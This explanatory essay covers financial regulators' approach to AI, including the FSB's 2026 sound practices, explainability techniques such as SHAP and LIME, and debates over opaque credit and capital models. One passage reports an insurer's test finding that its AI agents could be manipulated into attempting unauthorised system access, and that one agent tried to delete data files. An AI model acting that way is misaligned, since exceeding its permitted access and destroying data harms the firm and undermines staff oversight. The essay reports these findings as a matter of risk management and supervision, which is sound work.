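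In June 2026 the Board published a draft for comment, which it described as a "menu" of 12 sound practices, with case studies from financial firms (FSB, 2026). The final report appeared on 15 October, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Four of the practices cover how the whole firm governs AI, and the other eight cover particular systems, including how to assess risks, choose the technology, test and oversee it, and manage suppliers. Firms can take a lighter approach if they are small or the use is low-risk.

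The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) sound practices are close to the compilation of good practice that Prenio and Yong had suggested, but they aren't a standard. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), its slides for an outreach event in July, the FSB said it did not intend to establish one. The practices are voluntary and mainly for firms' boards and senior managers, so a country writing its first rules can borrow from them but still has no agreed minimum to meet.

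None of the 12 headings, as DIGIT lists them, mentions fairness or ethics either, although fairness was where Prenio and Yong had found the largest gap. The report may cover discrimination under another heading, such as data governance, and the Board's main concern is financial stability.

The FSB said its draft built on its own work and that of other standard-setting bodies and financial authorities. This is not evidence that Prenio's papers led to the draft. There were also more immediate pressures. GMA Network reported that regulators had stepped up their warnings after Anthropic released Mythos, an AI model that experts thought posed serious cyber risks to banks.

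The Board also had to address AI agents, which make human oversight harder than it looked in 2021. A person can review a loan decision before the bank sends it out, but according to the draft, an agent could stray from the firm's intentions before staff noticed or could intervene. In one of the final report's case studies, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

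The Board wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Firms could then keep much of the gain from automation and save their staff's attention for the riskiest steps. But the person asked for approval may still find it easier to say yes.

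## Should a bank be allowed to use a model it cannot fully explain?

A person who has to approve an AI model's output can't check it properly if nobody knows why the model produced it. In 2021, Prenio and Yong treated transparency as something supervisors need before they can assess a model at all. In *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), they and two new co-authors were more permissive. They suggested that regulators could let a bank use a model it can't fully explain if the model clearly outperforms simpler ones and the bank takes extra precautions.

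Fernando Pérez-Cruz is a machine-learning researcher who advises the BIS on innovation and is an adjunct professor at ETH Zurich, according to his BIS profile. Fernando Restoy, who has written with Prenio about cloud providers, became the FSI's Chair in January 2017. He was previously deputy governor of the Bank of Spain, according to his BIS profile.

### Why supervisors want explanations

Explanations can help protect a firm's solvency. If an insurer's model underprices some risk and nobody can see how it sets prices, the insurer may not notice until the claims come in. Explanations also help to detect discrimination, since a lender that doesn't know which facts about applicants lead to rejections may not realise that it is turning people away unlawfully. And supervisors want to hold firms responsible for their decisions, which is difficult when managers can't explain them.

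Supervisors have worried about this since long before the current AI models. In 2001, when the Basel Committee was preparing to let banks use their own models to calculate capital, it warned that a "black box" that staff don't understand gives no confidence in a bank's estimates. Some banks have still adopted AI, including Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank that has used machine learning to calculate its capital for credit risk.

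Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish between "interpretable" and "explainable", which people often use interchangeably. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its inner workings, as with a decision tree, where each answer leads to another question or to a result. It is explainable if someone can give reasons for its output, even without being able to follow the calculation. Both are matters of degree. A large neural network is not interpretable, so a bank that uses one has to rely on techniques that explain its output afterwards.

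### How the techniques work

SHAP is the best known of these. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. In lending, SHAP divides the model's result among the facts about the applicant.

Suppose a model predicts that an applicant has a 30% risk of default, and the bank wants to know how much of this is due to the applicant's income and how much to existing debt. The predicted risk is 10% without either fact, 16% with income alone, 20% with debt alone and 30% with both. If income is added first, it adds 6 points and debt then adds 14. If debt is added first, it adds 10 points and income then adds 10. SHAP averages the two orders, so income accounts for 8 points and debt for 12, which together make up the 20 points between 10% and 30%.

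The order matters because low income and high debt are worse in combination than their separate effects suggest. SHAP splits this extra risk evenly between them, so the final figures don't show the combined effect. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software usually estimates the average. The software also has to replace the "missing" facts, often with values from other customers, and different replacements can give different answers.

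LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, with a little more income or a little less debt, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results. The formula roughly matches the model for people very like this applicant, but may be useless for anyone else.

A third technique, the counterfactual, looks for the smallest change that would have altered the decision. The bank might tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved the loan if they earned £45,000. This is probably the most useful kind of explanation for a customer, but it gives a supervisor little idea of how the model treats borrowers in general.

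All these techniques have faults. An explanation may be inaccurate because it describes a simplified version of what the model does. It may also be unstable, giving two almost identical applicants very different reasons. An explanation that holds for one set of customers may not hold for a wider group. Researchers have also shown that people can manipulate a model so that its explanations hide improper decisions.

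Pérez-Cruz and colleagues advise banks to use several explanation techniques together. That should catch some errors. But there is no accepted test of whether an explanation is correct, so it is unclear what a bank should do when the techniques disagree. A bank defending a rejection would also be tempted to show the customer whichever explanation looked best.

Large language models are even harder to explain. Their output is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers, and the firms that use them often don't know what data the developer trained them on. Many can write out their reasoning, but even a convincing account may not match how the model produced its answer.

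### What the guidelines require

Few national authorities have guidelines on model risk, the potential harm from a model that is wrong or misused. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six documents from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple mentioned explainability by name, but many provisions across the six are hard to meet without it.

| Provision | What the guidelines expected | Difficulty with a complex model |
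| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | In many cases, a board and senior managers who understand models well enough to challenge them | Even the developers may not know why the model gave a particular result |
| Documentation | A record of the model's theory, assumptions, logic and limits | Training may set billions of numbers without producing a theory that anyone can write down |
| Validation | Independent staff who check that the design is sound | They can test the results but can't follow the reasoning |
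| Monitoring | Checks on whether changed conditions have affected the model, and, in the US guidance, users who can question odd results | An odd result may be a mistake or a real pattern that people had missed |
| Audit and review | Auditors who check that the firm followed its process, and sometimes an independent review of the model itself | Auditors can check the process, but reviewers have the same problem as validators |

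The guidelines also called for stricter treatment of riskier models, and a model's complexity adds to its risk. They therefore required the most explanation for the models that were hardest to explain, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found somewhat ironic.

Models from outside suppliers are harder for a bank to explain, because a supplier may refuse to disclose how they work. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. The US guidance let banks rely more on testing how a supplier's model responds to different inputs and comparing it with other models. Japan accepted validation based on the best information available. The United Arab Emirates was much stricter and treated a supplier's model as unfit for use if the firm did not fully understand it.

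### What has changed in Canada and the United States

The Canadian and US documents have changed since the review. Canada's guideline was still a draft when the BIS published *Managing explanations* on 8 September 2025. Three days later, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's federally regulated banks and insurers, issued the final version, *Guideline E-23* (2025). It takes effect on 1 May 2027.

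Under the guideline, the explanation a firm needs can vary with what the model is for, how independently it operates and whom it could affect. Firms should consider other controls for black-box models. They may approve a model with known weaknesses if they have measures to compensate or if the people responsible for it justify using it anyway. This is close to what Pérez-Cruz and colleagues proposed, though the last option is looser than their proposal. Given the dates, their paper could hardly have influenced the guideline.

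Neither US document in the review is still in effect. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its handbook on model risk management, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It no longer treats checking a model's theory as essential in every case. For some models, measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may be more practical.

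The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from this guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which include some of the models that are hardest to explain.

The OCC partly filled that gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners ("super intelligence" is the US administration's name for AI). Examiners are to focus mainly on what could go wrong and how much the system can do on its own, so a simple program that can send payments may be rated riskier than an advanced model that only drafts documents. Explainability is one of several factors a bank may consider when it classifies a use of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm says the framework creates no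 new requirements for banks.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wanted more flexibility about explanation, but only with safeguards. The US agencies have become more flexible without making the safeguards compulsory.

### The proposed bargain

They propose basing explainability requirements on how a bank uses a model. A bank can use an opaque model to summarise documents, but it needs good explanations of the output when it uses a model to decide who gets a loan. For important decisions, regulators could require either a model that is explainable by design or adequate techniques for explaining an opaque one.

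Developers could also be required to justify choosing a complex model over a simple one by running both in quite different conditions and showing how much better the complex one did. This would at least stop banks from using a neural network just because it was fashionable.

More controversially, a regulator could grant a waiver for a model that falls short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the regulator would consider how risky the use was. In return, the bank might have to test the model's consistency often, monitor its output, manage its data more carefully and have people oversee it. Automatic "circuit breakers" would stop the model in extreme conditions. If a failure could do serious harm, the bank would also need to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

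The argument for the waiver is that if an opaque model is better at predicting which borrowers will default, a bank that can't use it will make more bad loans and turn away more good customers. Under the Basel rules, a bank's estimates should be "plausible and intuitive", but a counterintuitive estimate can turn out to be more accurate.

The safeguards are weaker than they look, though. Consistency tests can show that a model gives the same answer every time, but not that the answer is right. Loans can take years to go bad, so a bank may not know that it should withdraw a model until it has lent a lot of money with it. Human oversight also suffers from the problem Prenio and Yong described in 2021. Reviewers already have reasons to go along with a model, and they find it even harder to overrule one when they can't see how it reached its answer.

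### Limits on capital models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues were more cautious about models that calculate regulatory capital. A bank has an incentive to use a model that produces a low capital requirement, and an opaque model makes it harder for the supervisor to tell whether the low figure is justified. They suggested allowing opaque models only for certain risks and exposures, or applying a stricter output floor than Basel III does for traditional models.

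An output floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Basel III sets the floor at 72.5% of what the regulator's standard method gives, and on the Basel Committee's timetable it applies in full from 2028. Suppose the standard method gives a bank €100 million of risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for how risky they are), while its own models give €60 million. The bank has to use €72.5 million, so at the basic 8% capital requirement it needs €5.8 million of capital instead of €4.8 million. If a regulator raised the floor to 90% for opaque models, the bank would need €7.2 million.

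The Basel floor applies to a bank's total, so high risk estimates from other models could hide an estimate from an AI model that was far too low. A stricter floor would probably have to apply separately to the AI model's results. It would limit the damage from a bad model without anyone having to understand it, which makes it one of the more convincing safeguards in the paper. But a higher floor also weakens the incentive that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wanted to preserve, because the bank can save less capital by using the model. With a 90% floor, it could save at most a tenth of what the standard method requires.

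In 2021 Prenio and Yong suggested stricter transparency requirements and supervisory approval for capital models. The 2025 paper still treats these models as a special case, but it describes a way for banks to use one that doesn't meet the usual standard. The new co-authors may have prompted this change, or Prenio and Yong may have changed their minds as AI improved.

### The case for simpler models

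Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that people should use models that are interpretable from the start, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation matches the model for 90% of applicants, it misdescribes the decision for the other 10%, and the bank may not know which ones.

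Rudin also disputed the idea that accuracy and interpretability generally conflict. Simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data comes in meaningful columns, such as age or number of missed payments. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to predict reoffending. A short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

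Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite others who make similar points. In a 2023 report, OSFI and the Global Risk Institute noted that complex models don't always predict better, and Alonso-Robisco and others (2025) proposed constraining a credit model during training to improve both its predictions and its interpretability.

The insurance supervisors' association, the IAIS, allowed for both views in its 2025 paper on AI. Insurers could use only simple, explainable systems, or use complex ones just to challenge and refine traditional models. They could choose a simpler model where the risks are high or the explanation techniques are inadequate. But the IAIS accepted that some systems may never be explainable enough, and said insurers should then consider other measures, such as guardrails and human oversight.

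Rudin's argument is strongest for ordinary lending, where most of the data already comes in columns. It is weaker for reading contracts or insurance reports, which interpretable models may not be able to do. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so even a decision tree may be too hard to interpret if it has hundreds of branches.

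Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues (2025) suggest that regulators make banks justify complexity, which would require much the same comparison between models. They disagree with Rudin about what to do when the black box performs better.

The 2025 paper does not itself measure how often that happens. A good test would have two independent teams work from the same loan records, one building the best interpretable model it could and the other the best black box. The teams would then compare how the models handled later loans, including some from a recession, looking at defaults, wrongful rejections and differences between groups. Researchers could also plant errors in both models and count how many the bank's reviewers found. If the black box predicted only slightly better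 and reviewers missed more of its errors, there would be little reason to grant a waiver.
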